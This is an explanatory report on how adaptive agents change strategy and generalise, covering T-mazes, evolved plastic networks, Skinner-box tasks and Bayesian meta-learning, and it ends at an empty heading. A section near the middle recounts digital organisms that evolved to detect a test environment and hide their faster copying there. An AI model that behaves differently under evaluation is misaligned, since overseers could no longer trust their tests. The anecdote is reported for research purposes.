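# Adaptive Agents and Generalisation: What a Change of Strategy Shows

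## How agents come to change their behaviour when the environment changes

An adaptive agent is a system that changes its behaviour when its environment changes. Researchers build such agents by, for example, evolving simulated robots over many generations, training game-playing programs on points scored, or setting a language model to work on a task with many steps. When an agent replaces a strategy that has stopped working with one that works, it may be using a general ability that would serve it just as well in a new environment. It may instead be using a response that training or evolution fitted to this particular kind of change, which can fail when the environment changes in some other way. An observer can't tell which from the change of strategy alone, because it looks the same in both cases.

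### Agents, environments and policies

A T-maze is a corridor that ends in a fork with a left and a right arm. Psychologists have used it since the early twentieth century to study memory in rats. Suppose food lies at the end of the left arm, out of sight from the fork. The *agent* is whatever chooses where to go, here a simulated robot controlled by a small neural network. The *environment* is everything the agent interacts with, including the walls, the food and the experimenter's rule for placing the food. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a *reward*, a number that scores how it is doing, such as 1 for reaching food and 0 otherwise. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) states that the reward signal defines the agent's goal. This is true of the problem the designer sets, but the trained agent may pursue a different goal.

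An *episode* is the interaction between two resets, here ten runs through the maze. The agent's memory is cleared before the first run and kept between runs. The *return* is the total reward over the episode, though many formal treatments give later rewards less weight. The *policy* is the rule that maps what the agent has observed so far to its next action, usually by giving each action a probability. In most current agents the policy is a neural network, whose weights (the numbers that set the strength of its connections) determine the rule.

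### A family of environments

A collection of mazes that look alike at the fork but differ in where the food is gives an agent something to adapt to, unlike a single maze with food always on the left. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) gave such collections a formal model. In a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an environment, the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and the action. In the contextual version, they also depend on a hidden setting called the context, $c$. The paper's example is a website whose visitors behave differently according to age, location and device. The site has to work out what sort of visitor it has while it is already dealing with them.

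Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a broader version. Their context can also set where the agent starts and what it sees, and the agent may or may not observe the context directly. Each value of $c$ picks out one environment, or *task*, and a probability $p(c)$ says how often each occurs. This $p(c)$ is the *task distribution*. If $G(\pi,c)$ is the return that policy $\pi$ can expect in environment $c$, the policy's score over the whole family is

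$$J(\pi)=\sum_c p(c)\,G(\pi,c).$$

Training covers only some values of $c$. In Procgen, a set of video games in which a program generates each level from a random seed, researchers usually train an agent on 200 levels of a game and then test it on the full range.

Kirk and colleagues require the context to stay fixed within an episode, which seems to rule out moving the food in a maze partway through one. One solution is for the context to describe the whole schedule, such as "left for five runs, then right". Another is to change the definition so that the context can change from step to step according to fixed probabilities, as *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (2022) does. Describing the schedule makes clear how much depends on which schedules training includes. If every training episode moved the food from left to right after the fifth run, a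 policy could earn a perfect score by counting runs, without responding to the food at all.

### What training selects for

Reinforcement learning improves a single policy by trial and error. The agent observes a state, acts, and receives the next state and a reward. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make actions that led to more reward more likely, and the cycle repeats, often many millions of times. This process selects for a high score on the formula above, with $p(c)$ confined to the training contexts. A context that never occurs in training contributes nothing to the sum, so the policy's behaviour there is a by-product of weights selected for their score in other contexts. That behaviour may be sensible, but training does not test it.

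Evolutionary search works on a population of policies and needs only one overall score, the fitness, for each. Blynel and Floreano, in *Levels of Dynamics and Adaptive Behavior in Evolutionary Neural Controllers*, used a population of 100 network controllers for a simulated robot that moved along a line with a possible reward area at either end. In each of 100 generations, the best 20 controllers produced five copies each, with small random changes and some exchange of parts between them. Selection favours whatever raises fitness, so the resulting behaviour depends on how fitness is measured. When fitness was simply the time spent on the reward, evolution produced robots that collected it at one end and ignored the other. Blynel and Floreano therefore scored each robot on $f_1+f_2-|f_1-f_2|$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the times spent on the reward when it lay on the left and on the right.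 This expression equals twice the smaller of the two times, so a robot that neglected either end scored nothing. With this score, evolution produced robots that could cope with both positions.

### Three time scales of change

Suppose the food moves from the left arm to the right, and an observer later finds robots turning right. The change in behaviour may have happened at any of three speeds.

The slowest way is for a population to change over generations. Some robots always turn left and some always turn right. After the move, the right-turners leave more copies, and eventually most robots turn right although no individual robot has changed its behaviour. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares this Darwinian process mathematically with a Lamarckian one, in which individuals improve their own behaviour and their lineage keeps the improvement. The speed of Darwinian adaptation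 depends on how much faster the well-adapted lineage grows, while the speed of Lamarckian adaptation depends on how fast individuals learn. With a learning parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the long-run Lamarckian rate is $-2\log(1-\lambda)$, which corresponds to an error that shrinks by a factor of $(1-\lambda)^2$ at each step. The Lamarckian process also works when no individual starts out with the right behaviour, whereas selection without mutation needs some individuals that already have it.

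An agent can adapt faster than this if its weights keep changing while it acts. When the robot turns left and finds nothing, the lack of reward alters its connections, so the next run starts from a slightly different policy. In the simulations of *How intelligence can change the course of evolution* (2017), where the environment changed too fast for natural selection to follow, learning adjusted the agents' behaviour to the changes and selection improved the learning. However, lifetime learning does not always evolve. *Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms* (2023) describes agents that alternated between two environments while evolution set how fast their weights changed. That rate rose with the distance between the environments and fell as the reward became noisier. When the environments alternated very quickly, the agents held a position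 between the two and never fully adapted to either.

An agent's behaviour can change fastest when only its memory of recent events changes and its weights stay the same. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) defines this *in-context adaptation* as the accumulation of evidence in the agent's context while the weights remain as they were after training. "Context" here means the record of past events available to the policy, not the hidden setting $c$. In a small network, this record may be the activity circulating through it. In a language model it is text, to which past attempts and their rewards can be added. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) also counts material stored outside the network.

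An agent can change at more than one of these speeds at once, and it is easy to credit the wrong one. *Evolving Spiking Networks with Variable Resistive Memories* (2015) uses a T-maze almost identical to the one described here. Once the simulated robot could reliably find the reward in the left arm, the experimenters moved the reward to the right arm and returned the robot to the start, without resetting its weights or the states of its neurons. The robot's synapses could change during its life, so a robot that found the new location may have done so because of altered connections as well as activity left over from earlier runs.

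### How a fixed policy can change strategy

A fixed policy can produce a change of strategy if it takes the whole history as its input. At the fork the robot sees the same walls on every run, so a rule that used only the present observation would have to turn the same way each time or choose at random with the same odds. A rule that uses the history could be to turn left on the first run, and after that to return to the last arm visited if it held food and try the other one if it didn't. If the food is on the left for five runs and on the right for the next five, the robot turns left six times, finds the arm empty on the sixth, and turns right from the seventh run on. It switches because its history now includes an empty left arm, while the rule stays the same. It collects food on nine runs out of ten, whereas always turning left, always turning right or choosing at random would collect it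 on five on average.

Training can produce such rules without anyone writing them down. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network, whose internal activity carries over from one step to the next, on a gambling task with two levers. The levers' payout probabilities were unknown and changed with every episode. On each trial, the network received its previous action and the resulting reward. After 20,000 training episodes of 100 trials each, the researchers froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new pairs of levers. It lost less reward than two standard hand-designed methods, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the best possible strategy. When the researchers withheld the reward signal and kept the other inputs, performance fell to chance. The network's improvement within an episode therefore depended on its history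 of inputs, particularly the past rewards.

Those levers kept their odds for a whole episode, but Blynel and Floreano's robots faced a reward that changed ends after three trials. Some of the robots were controlled by evolved networks with fixed weights. After the change, a typical one of these went to the old end, found no reward, reversed, and went straight to the new end on later trials. This counts as learning for a psychologist who looks for newly acquired and retained behaviour, but not for a neuroscientist who looks for changed synapses.

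### Three explanations of one turn to the right

In a slightly less predictable version of the maze, the arm with the food supplies it on only 80 per cent of visits. After a long time on the left, the food moves to the right. The robot turns left twice and finds nothing, then turns right, finds food and keeps turning right. At least three mechanisms would produce exactly this sequence of turns.

The simplest mechanism is a *behavioural switch*. The robot has two stored routines, one for each arm of the maze, and changes from one to the other after two runs in a row without a reward. Blynel found something similar in an evolved T-maze controller, described in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning-Like Abilities for Robots*, where the starting value of a single neuron determined which way the robot turned.

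The second is *task recognition*, working out which known task one is in. Training contained two tasks, food left and food right, and the robot weighs the evidence for each. Suppose it starts with a 5 per cent probability that the food has moved from left to right. The probability of finding the left arm empty is 0.2 if the task is still food left and 1 if it is now food right. By Bayes' rule, the first empty run lowers the probability of food left from 95 to 79 per cent, so the robot keeps going left. The second lowers it to 43 per cent, so the robot goes right.

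*Task learning* means working out how to act in a task the agent was not trained on. Suppose the robot estimates the reward in each arm and, after every run, moves its estimate for the arm it chose halfway towards the reward it received. The estimate for the left arm starts at 0.8, from long experience, and the estimate for the untried right arm starts at a default of 0.3. Two runs to the left with no reward lower the left arm's estimate to 0.4 and then to 0.2. This is below 0.3, so the robot goes right.

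The three robots come apart only when the experimenter does something new. Open a third arm straight ahead and put the food there. The robot with the switch goes on alternating between its two routines. The recogniser shifts its belief back and forth between two tasks, neither of which it is in. The learner tries the left arm twice and the right arm once, and by the fourth run it is heading straight on, because that direction still has its default value of 0.3. (It must of course be able to walk straight on, and to keep a value for doing so.)

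Researchers explain how these agents adapt in roughly two ways, as recognition or as learning. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, report that early agents of this kind did well only on tasks similar to their training tasks. One hypothesis is that the networks identified the nearest training task and acted as if they were in it. More recent agents cope with tasks further from training. Moeini, Wang and colleagues attribute this to a more advanced learning algorithm running inside the fixed network, but list why these agents generalise better as an open problem.

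Calling the third robot's adaptation genuine and the other two narrow mixes two questions: over what range of environments the agent's changes of behaviour still work, and what mechanism produces them. Both answers come in degrees. When only two tasks are possible, a recogniser's whole belief is a single number, which one neuron could hold, so the recogniser differs little from a switch. The learner also has limits. If the food changed arms after every run, a learner that stored one value per arm could never represent the rule, whereas a crude switch that changed arms each time it found food would succeed on every run, provided it started on the right side. Wang and colleagues report that even the procedure their network acquired was fitted to the statistics of its training tasks. A useful description of an adaptive agent therefore has to include which changes it can handle and what in the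 agent handles them. The rest of this report covers how to find that out for agents whose workings are much harder to read than a three-line rule, and what the answer implies about the ways AI systems fail.

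## Evolved agents: switching between stored behaviours or learning new ones

Much of the early research on evolved robots could not distinguish learning from switching between stored behaviours, because it relied on the T-maze. In the usual experiment, the food moves between two arms and the fitness score covers both positions, so no new position is left for testing the robots after evolution. Tonelli and Mouret (2011), in *On the Relationships between Synaptic Plasticity and Generative Systems*, asked whether such experiments had produced controllers that can learn or ones that select between two behaviours evolved in advance. A high score does not settle the question, since Vassiliades and Christodoulou (2015) obtained optimal adaptive behaviour in T-maze tasks with networks built around explicit "switch neurons".

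### Definitions

Mouret and Tonelli (2014), in *Artificial Evolution of Plastic Neural Networks*, defined this distinction formally. Their agent faces several stimuli and several possible actions, and an *association set* lists the rewarded action for each stimulus. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the collection of all possible association sets and $F$ the collection used to score fitness. If $F=\mathcal{A}$, as in the T-maze, they call the experiment an evolution of *behavioural switches*. An agent has *general learning abilities* if it can learn every set in $\mathcal{A}$, whatever random values its changeable connections start from. The interesting case is an agent that has these abilities even though $F$ contained only some of the sets.

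Under this definition, whether switches have evolved depends on what the experimenter tested. A network evolved on every association set may well contain a learning rule, but the experiment gives no evidence of one. General learning ability is always relative to $\mathcal{A}$. For example, an agent that can learn every pairing of four lights with four levers may be unable to learn anything else.

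Mouret and Tonelli also distinguish *behavioural robustness*, the ability to keep up the same behaviour when the body or the environment changes. In their example, Urzelai and Floreano evolved controllers with changeable connections for a robot that had to switch on a light. These controllers coped with new sensory conditions, a rearranged arena, a different robot and the move from simulation to a physical machine, whereas a network with fixed weights did not. But the connections kept changing as the robot moved from one part of the task to the next, and the robot did not necessarily retain what it had "learned". Changeable connections therefore do not prove that a robot is learning, and Blynel and Floreano's fixed-weight robots show that a robot can change its choice without them.

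### How a reward can change connections

*Synaptic plasticity* is the strengthening or weakening of connections between neurons during an agent's life. The best-known rule goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that neurons that fire together become more strongly connected. *Born to Learn* (Soltoggio, Stanley and Risi, 2017), a review of evolved plastic networks, gives the simplest form of the rule, in which the connection changes by $\eta\,a_i\,a_j$, where $a_j$ and $a_i$ are the activities of the sending and receiving neurons and $\eta$ is a learning rate. On its own, this rule strengthens whatever the network does, whether right or wrong.

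Evolved networks often add *neuromodulation*, which imitates the way chemicals such as dopamine regulate plasticity in the brain. Some neurons become modulatory: they leave the receiving neuron's activity alone and control how its incoming connections change. In the version that Tonelli and Mouret used,

$$m_i=\phi\Big(\sum_{j\in M_i} w_{ij}\,a_j\Big),\qquad \Delta w_{ij}=\eta\,m_i\,a_i\,a_j .$$

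Here $M_i$ contains the modulatory neurons that feed neuron $i$, the function $\phi$ maps their total to between $-1$ and $1$, and $\eta$ is 0.04. Suppose a light comes on, the network presses a lever, and the neurons for both are fully active. If the lever was right and $m_i$ is $1$, an excitatory connection between them grows by 0.04 in one time step; if it was wrong and $m_i$ is $-1$, the connection shrinks by the same amount. Connections from lights that are off do not change, because $a_j$ is zero.

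The formula does not make $m_i$ follow the reward. Evolution has to find wiring that does, and that also confines the change to the lever the network pressed.

### 256 tasks in a Skinner box

A Skinner box is a cage in which an animal learns, through food and electric shocks, which lever to press when a light comes on. *On the Relationships between Generative Encodings, Regularity, and Learning Abilities* (Tonelli and Mouret, 2013) simulates one with four lights and four levers. Each light has one correct lever, and several lights may share a lever, so there are $4^4=256$ association sets. The network receives the state of the lights, a reward or punishment straight after each action, and a copy of the action. A random draw, strongly weighted towards the most active output, decides which lever it presses, so it can try levers it does not yet favour.

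For each association set, the experimenters gave the changeable connections random starting values, ran 90 learning episodes and then counted the correct responses. The fitness score covered one to seven sets, chosen at random and fixed for the whole run. Each run evolved 400 networks for up to 4,000 generations and stopped as soon as one network achieved a perfect score. Selection also rewarded networks for behaving differently from others in the run. Without a reward of this kind, learning may never evolve, because a network that cannot learn often solves much of the task and outcompetes the first networks that learn, but poorly.

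Tonelli and Mouret then tested the best network of each run on all 256 sets. They called the result, which runs from 0 to 1, its general learning abilities score. They also varied the genetic encoding, the way in which a genome describes a network:

- A *direct encoding* lists every neuron and every connection separately, so a mutation can alter one connection and leave the rest alone.
- A *map-based encoding* describes groups of four identical neurons and a few ways of joining groups, either one to one or one to all. Whatever happens to one neuron in a group happens to the other three.
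- The *HNN encoding*, a simplified version of a method called HyperNEAT, places the neurons in space. An evolved mathematical function takes the positions of two neurons and returns whether a connection exists and how strong it is. This favours symmetrical patterns without enforcing them.

With three encodings, seven sizes of training collection and 30 repetitions of each, the experiment came to 630 runs.

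Under the direct encoding, the score on all 256 sets rose roughly linearly with the number of training sets. Under the map-based encoding, networks scored much higher from the start. Tonelli and Mouret found that directly encoded networks needed at least six training sets to score similarly to map-based networks with two. The statistical test found no difference between those two groups, but this doesn't show that they were equal. HNN networks generally scored in between. All the networks compared had perfect scores on their own training sets, so fitness alone would not have distinguished them.

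### What a switch could have scored

If a network stores $n$ complete association sets and uses the reward only to find out which one applies, it masters $n$ of the 256 sets and scores $n/256$, or 0.027 for seven sets. A network that learns new associations can score close to 1, so by this measure the test separates the two cases almost perfectly.

The count assumes that each set is scored as either learned or not, as the main text of the 2013 paper describes. The methods section instead describes credit for each correct light, which gives a higher score to a network that switches between stored behaviours. A network that always gives the same four responses gets a quarter of the lights right on average across all 256 sets, so it scores 0.25. A network that stores seven random sets and always settles on the closest match scores about 0.55.

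A network might also store individual light-lever pairs. Suppose it has a connection for each pair that was rewarded in at least one training set, and uses the reward to choose among these connections, one light at a time. For a given light, the chance that a particular lever is never rewarded in $n$ random training sets is $(3/4)^n$, so the network's expected share of correct lights is $1-(3/4)^n$.

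| Training sets | Stores whole sets, credit for whole sets | Stores whole sets, credit for each light | Stores single pairs, credit for each light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0.023 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 7 | 0.027 | 0.55 | 0.87 |

These figures are averages over random draws of training sets, and they exclude lucky guesses. According to Tonelli and Mouret, the best directly encoded network evolved on six sets scored 0.99. A network that only switched between six whole sets could not score that high under either way of counting. Stored pairs are harder to rule out, because six sets contain 24 pairings and a favourable draw could include all 16 possible pairs of a light and a lever. A network that had only stored those pairs could then score 1.

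The map-based networks give better evidence of learning beyond the training material. Two training sets contain at most eight of the 16 pairs, so a network limited to stored pairs could get no more than half the lights right, guesses aside. But Mouret and Tonelli report that one or two training sets are enough for map-based networks to gain the ability to learn all 256. These networks can learn to press a lever for a light even if none of their ancestors ever received a reward for that pair.

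However, a network that stores all 16 pairs is in effect four switches with four positions each, which together allow all 256 combinations. By Mouret and Tonelli's definition, this device has general learning abilities in the Skinner box. The switch neurons of Vassiliades and Christodoulou work similarly, since their modulatory pathway goes systematically through the permutations of each switch's incoming connections. The figure $n/256$ therefore rules out only a switch between whole strategies. There is no sharp boundary between smaller, independent switches and learning, and a perfect set of such switches would score the same in this box as a perfect learner.

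### Where the generality came from

The map-based networks had seen very little, so their ability to learn unfamiliar pairs must depend heavily on how the genome built them. Tonelli and Mouret attribute this ability to *regularity*, the repetition of the same structure within a network. They measured regularity by counting automorphisms, the ways of exchanging neurons that leave the wiring unchanged. A network with no symmetry has one, because leaving every neuron in place counts. A network that contains the same sub-network four times has at least $4!=24$, because the four copies can be rearranged in 24 ways.

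Every map-based network had some symmetry, as did 80 to 100 per cent of the HNN networks, depending on the number of training sets. Only 20 per cent of directly encoded networks had any symmetry with one training set, but 60 to 70 per cent did with six or more. Selection on a wider range of tasks therefore produced some of the regularity that the other encodings supplied from the start. When Tonelli and Mouret compared directly encoded networks with one another, the symmetrical ones scored better on the 256 sets, so the link between regularity and learning is not just a side effect of comparing three different encodings.

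Networks with more automorphisms don't always score higher, though. The directly encoded network that scored 0.99 had only two, and seems to have relied on a single modulatory neuron that controlled all its plastic connections. An HNN network evolved on one set had 24 but scored 0.70, because its repetitions were in parts of the network that contributed little to learning.

Repetition helps in this task because the rule "strengthen the connection if the reward comes" is the same for every light and every lever. If evolution discovers the rule for one light, an encoding that copies structure will apply it to the other three, whether or not any training set required it. With a direct encoding, each connection needs its own mutation and its own selective advantage. Tonelli and Mouret describe the extra connections as by-products of the encoding rather than connections that selection favoured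 directly.

This makes the encoding a kind of assumption about the world, and here the assumption happened to be correct. In a box where one light required a different learning rule from the others, treating all four alike would be a handicap. Tonelli and Mouret had already acknowledged this drawback in 2011, citing experiments in which HyperNEAT performed worse as problems became less regular. They proposed that plasticity could compensate by fine-tuning individual connections during the agent's life.

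The experiment also never required a network to unlearn anything, because the program gave the changeable connections fresh random values before each new association set. It therefore shows whether an agent can learn an unfamiliar task from a clean start, but not whether the agent would detect that a familiar task had changed and abandon a habit that used to work, which the T-maze tests. The reward was never delayed either, so the networks never had to identify which of several past actions had earned it. Tonelli and Mouret tried nothing harder than four lights and four levers because single runs already took up to eight hours.

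### More tasks during evolution

The slow rise under the direct encoding agrees with older results. In 1990 David Chalmers evolved a learning rule for a small network with five inputs and one output. Mouret and Tonelli report that he had to use at least 10 of 30 sets of patterns during evolution before the rule worked on 10 unfamiliar sets. Soltoggio and colleagues report that a fifth of his runs produced the delta rule, a standard method that changes each connection in proportion to the network's error. In 1991 Fontanari and Meir repeated the approach with connections that could take only two values, and also found that evolving on more tasks improved performance on new ones. Networks trained by other methods show a comparable threshold in the number of training tasks.

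Evolving an agent on every situation it might meet soon becomes impossible. With $k$ lights and $k$ levers, there are $k^k$ association sets, or 3,125 for five of each and ten billion for ten. Niv and colleagues dealt with this in a simulation of foraging bumblebees by randomly reassigning rewards to flower colours in every generation. Their evolved bees learned new combinations of colour and reward. A bee that inherited a preference for one colour would have no lasting advantage, since its offspring would face a different assignment.

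However, random variation does not always lead to learning. When Stanley and colleagues randomised a foraging task in a similar way, they were surprised to find that plastic connections did not help. A varying environment calls for some response, and learning during life is only one that can evolve.

### What a changing environment selects for

The pace of environmental change matters as well as its range. In the simulations described earlier, agents settled on a compromise when two environments alternated very quickly. A lineage can also evolve one fixed policy that does well in every environment, in which case there is no change of strategy to explain.

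Milano, Carvalho and Nolfi (2017) studied agents of this last sort in *Moderate Environmental Variation Promotes the Evolution of Robust Solutions*. Their agent was a cart that had to keep two poles upright while the slope of the ground, the friction and the starting position varied. A network with ten recurrent internal neurons controlled the cart, and the network's weights stayed fixed during the agent's life. Each agent went through several trials under different conditions. These conditions stayed the same throughout evolution in one version of the experiment, changed every generation in another, and changed every 100 generations in a third.

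The experimenters tested the evolved agents on 1,000 random combinations of conditions. With the best settings for each version, agents averaged about 659 points out of 1,000 if they had evolved in an unchanging environment, about 710 if it had changed every generation, and about 760 if it had changed every 100 generations. Testing each agent under more conditions did not make up for the lack of change between generations. Changing the environment at any interval from 10 to 200 generations worked about equally well.

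Milano and colleagues suggest that changes in conditions keep the population evolving, while a stable period gives selection time to establish useful traits. Agents in the intermediate version did change more between generations, in both genes and behaviour, and across runs more change was associated with better performance, with a correlation of about 0.5. This supports the explanation but does not prove it. The test conditions came from the same ranges of slope, friction and starting position as the conditions during evolution, so the experiment shows that the agents are robust within those ranges, but not what they would do on a steeper slope.

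Barnes and colleagues report in *Behavioural Plasticity Can Help Evolving Agents in Dynamic Environments but at the Cost of Volatility* that adding neuromodulation can raise the fitness of agents that evolve in changing environments. Modulated agents did better on average than unmodulated ones, but their evolution was much less steady.

### Over-fitting by natural selection

A lineage can generalise even if none of its members learns anything. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, evolved model RNA structures and logic circuits while repeatedly changing the goal. Each goal combined the same sub-goals in a different way. For example, a circuit might have to report whether two conditions both held, and later whether at least one of them did. These populations adapted readily to new goals made from the same sub-goals, because they already had parts that computed the separate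 conditions and needed few mutations to recombine them. They would not have this advantage with a goal made from unfamiliar sub-goals.

Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, asked when evolution finds such reusable structure and when it memorises. In their model, a network of interacting genes turns an embryonic pattern of gene activity into an adult pattern, and fitness measures how close the adult comes to the current target. They picture the targets as insects with or without antennae, forewings, hindwings and a tail. The class contained eight targets, but the population was selected towards only three, one after another in repeated cycles. They then kept the evolved gene interactions, started development from random embryonic patterns and recorded which adults resulted. If evolution had captured the structure of the class, these adults should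 include some of the five targets not used during evolution.

The obstacle is what machine-learning researchers call *over-fitting*, in which a system adjusts to accidental features of its training examples and does worse on new ones. If each of the three familiar insects had either both forewings and antennae or neither, a gene network that linked the two features would produce all three insects reliably but could never produce an insect with only one of the features. Selection favours that link because it reduces the number of unfit offspring in the environments that actually occur.

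Kouvaris and colleagues found that techniques for improving generalisation in machine learning also worked for evolved development. Adding random noise to the targets or a fitness penalty on gene interactions made development more likely to produce unfamiliar members of the class. When the parts of the target varied independently, a penalty that favoured fewer interactions worked better than one that favoured weaker interactions. Here too, generalisation was poor when the targets switched too fast or too slowly.

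The benefit of a penalty on connections seems to contradict the Skinner box experiment, from which Tonelli and Mouret concluded that flexible behaviour depends on keeping many connections that bring no immediate advantage. The results probably differ because the new tasks did. To handle an unfamiliar insect, an agent must lack a link that happened to fit the training examples, and a penalty on connections helps to remove it. To learn an unfamiliar association set, an agent needs a link between a light and a lever that no training set ever used, and the penalty would remove that link too. The only kind of simplicity that helped in both cases was a short description, which consisted of a few gene interactions in the insect task and a single learning rule copied many times in the Skinner box.

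### Programs that behaved differently under test

The hardest case to classify comes from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), which collects anecdotes from researchers whose simulations took unexpected turns. Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves with occasional mutations and compete for processing time. An organism could speed up its copying by performing certain computational tasks. Ofria wanted to study the effects of mutation without this kind of improvement, so whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

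Copying rates then stopped rising for a time, as expected, but later began to climb again. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when those inputs appeared and to copy themselves quickly everywhere else, so the test registered no improvement and the mutants survived.

Judged by what it achieves, the organism's behaviour is sophisticated, because it identifies a test and conceals an ability. But the mechanism can be as simple as comparing some input numbers with a stored pattern, which makes it a two-position behavioural switch that depends on a single cue. Ofria removed the cue by giving the test environment random inputs like those of the normal one. If the switch had been the only cause of the rise, the rise should have ended then.

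It continued by a different route, with organisms now using random numbers to decide whether to perform the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test without showing its faster rate, and could then benefit from the task in the normal environment. This strategy needs no cue, so it works however closely the test resembles ordinary conditions.

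Mutation and selection overcame both obstacles, over many generations in which a great many mutants were deleted. No individual organism did so, but an observer who followed only the copying rates would have seen only that both obstacles were overcome. Each organism carried a fixed program that suited one version of the test, and a program that relied on the old inputs did not work with the new ones. Ofria finally stopped the rise in copying rates by doing without a separate test. He tracked the rates along each line of descent in the normal environment, and removed any organism there that was about to copy itself faster than its ancestors.

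## Recognising a known task or learning an unfamiliar one

Tonelli and Mouret had to infer how their evolved networks adapted from the networks' scores on unfamiliar tasks. For some simple prediction problems, researchers can test this more directly. They can calculate what a perfect recogniser of the training tasks would predict and what a perfect learner of any task of the same type would predict, then train a network and measure which set of predictions its own are closer to.

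### Training a memory to adapt

*Memory-based meta-learning* trains a network on many tasks so that it can adapt to each one through its memory alone. The lever-pulling network of Wang and colleagues is an example. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, describe the procedure in its simplest form, for a network that predicts the next item in a sequence. With coin tosses it goes as follows:

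1. The program draws a task at random from the task distribution $p(c)$. Here a task is a coin with a particular probability of heads, its bias.
2. It resets the network's memory to the same starting state as in every other episode.
3. The network gives a probability for the next toss, the program tosses the coin, and the result goes into the network's memory. This repeats for a fixed number of tosses.
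4. Each prediction receives a *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what actually happened. If the network gave heads a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22 for heads and 1.61 for tails.
5. After a batch of episodes, the program adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss, then draws new coins.

The weights stay fixed after training. The network never receives the coin's bias, so it can improve on a general guess only by using the tosses so far.

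Ortega and colleagues show that a network with limited memory can also meta-learn from a single long stream of data, even if nobody has designed a collection of tasks for it. Its memory keeps returning to earlier states, and each return works like the start of a new episode. The designers then cannot easily control what the network learns.

### Why this training favours Bayesian prediction

Let $x$ be a whole sequence of tosses, $P(x\mid c)$ its probability with coin $c$, and $q(x)$ the probability that the network gives it. The expected loss is

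$$-\sum_c p(c)\sum_x P(x\mid c)\log q(x)=-\sum_x P(x)\log q(x),\qquad P(x)=\sum_c p(c)\,P(x\mid c).$$

The coin has disappeared from the right-hand side. Only $P(x)$ remains, the probability of the sequence averaged over all the coins in training. By a standard result of information theory, the loss is smallest when $q=P$. For the next toss $x_t$, given the earlier tosses $x_{<t}$, this means

$$q(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_c P(c\mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t\mid c).$$

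The best predictor therefore calculates how probable each coin is given the tosses so far, then averages the predictions for each coin, weighted by those probabilities. This is *Bayes-optimal* prediction, with the task distribution as the prior. Training only has to find network weights that produce the same outputs, so the network need not carry out any explicit Bayesian calculation.

If every coin bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely in training, the optimal prediction for the probability that the next toss is heads, after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, is $(h+1)/(n+2)$. The order of the tosses doesn't matter, so an ideal memory needs only two counts. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten tosses and plotted its memory states in two dimensions. The states formed nearly the same grid as the possible pairs of counts, and heads-tails and tails-heads led to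 almost the same point.

The argument assumes that the network can represent the optimal predictor and that training finds it. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the conclusion on ten prediction tasks and four two-lever gambling tasks, all simple enough to solve exactly. After training, the networks' predictions and winnings were almost indistinguishable from the optimal ones.

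Mikulik and colleagues also compared the internal workings of the trained networks and the Bayes-optimal agents. One agent *simulates* another if every internal state of the second corresponds to a state of the first, and the same inputs lead both to corresponding states and the same outputs. They trained a separate network to translate between the two sets of states. The Bayes-optimal agents simulated the trained networks very well, but the trained networks did not always simulate the Bayes-optimal agents accurately. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more information than they need. For example, a network may have separate states for heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, while the optimal agent has one state for both, and a translation cannot map one state to two. The matching outputs are stronger evidence than the matching states, because on the gambling tasks even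 untrained networks had states that translated fairly well.

### One coin and two priors

The result is often a reason for confidence in trained agents, but it guarantees optimal behaviour only on average over the training tasks. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses. One predictor was trained on coins whose probability of heads was either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal frequency. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. After 60 heads and 40 tails the odds are $4^{20}$, or about a trillion to one, so this predictor gives heads a probability of 0.8 on the next toss. A predictor trained on coins with all probabilities of heads equally likely gives $61/102$, or about 0.60.

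| Heads so far | Two-coin predictor | Uniform predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 80 of 100 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 60 of 100 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Both predictors adapted, in that they started at 0.5 and changed their predictions in response to the evidence. If the coin's true bias is 0.6 and another bet with the same prize pays out with probability 0.7, an agent that relies on the two-coin predictor wrongly bets on the coin and wins 60 per cent of the time. An agent that relies on the uniform predictor takes the other bet and wins 70 per cent of the time. The two-coin predictor's average log loss on this coin is 0.78, which is worse than the 0.69 it would have had by staying at 0.5.

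More tosses do not help, because the predictor's prior gives 0.6 a probability of zero, and no amount of evidence can raise it. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the odds rise to $4^{200}$, so the predictor becomes more certain of a bias that the coin does not have.

On a coin with a bias of 0.8, however, the narrow prior is an advantage. The two-coin predictor is nearly right after five tosses, while the uniform predictor takes about a hundred to come as close. The uniform predictor's prior is also narrow, because it assumes that the tosses are independent. If a coin strictly alternated between heads and tails, the uniform predictor would keep predicting about 0.5 forever.

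### Coins that change without warning

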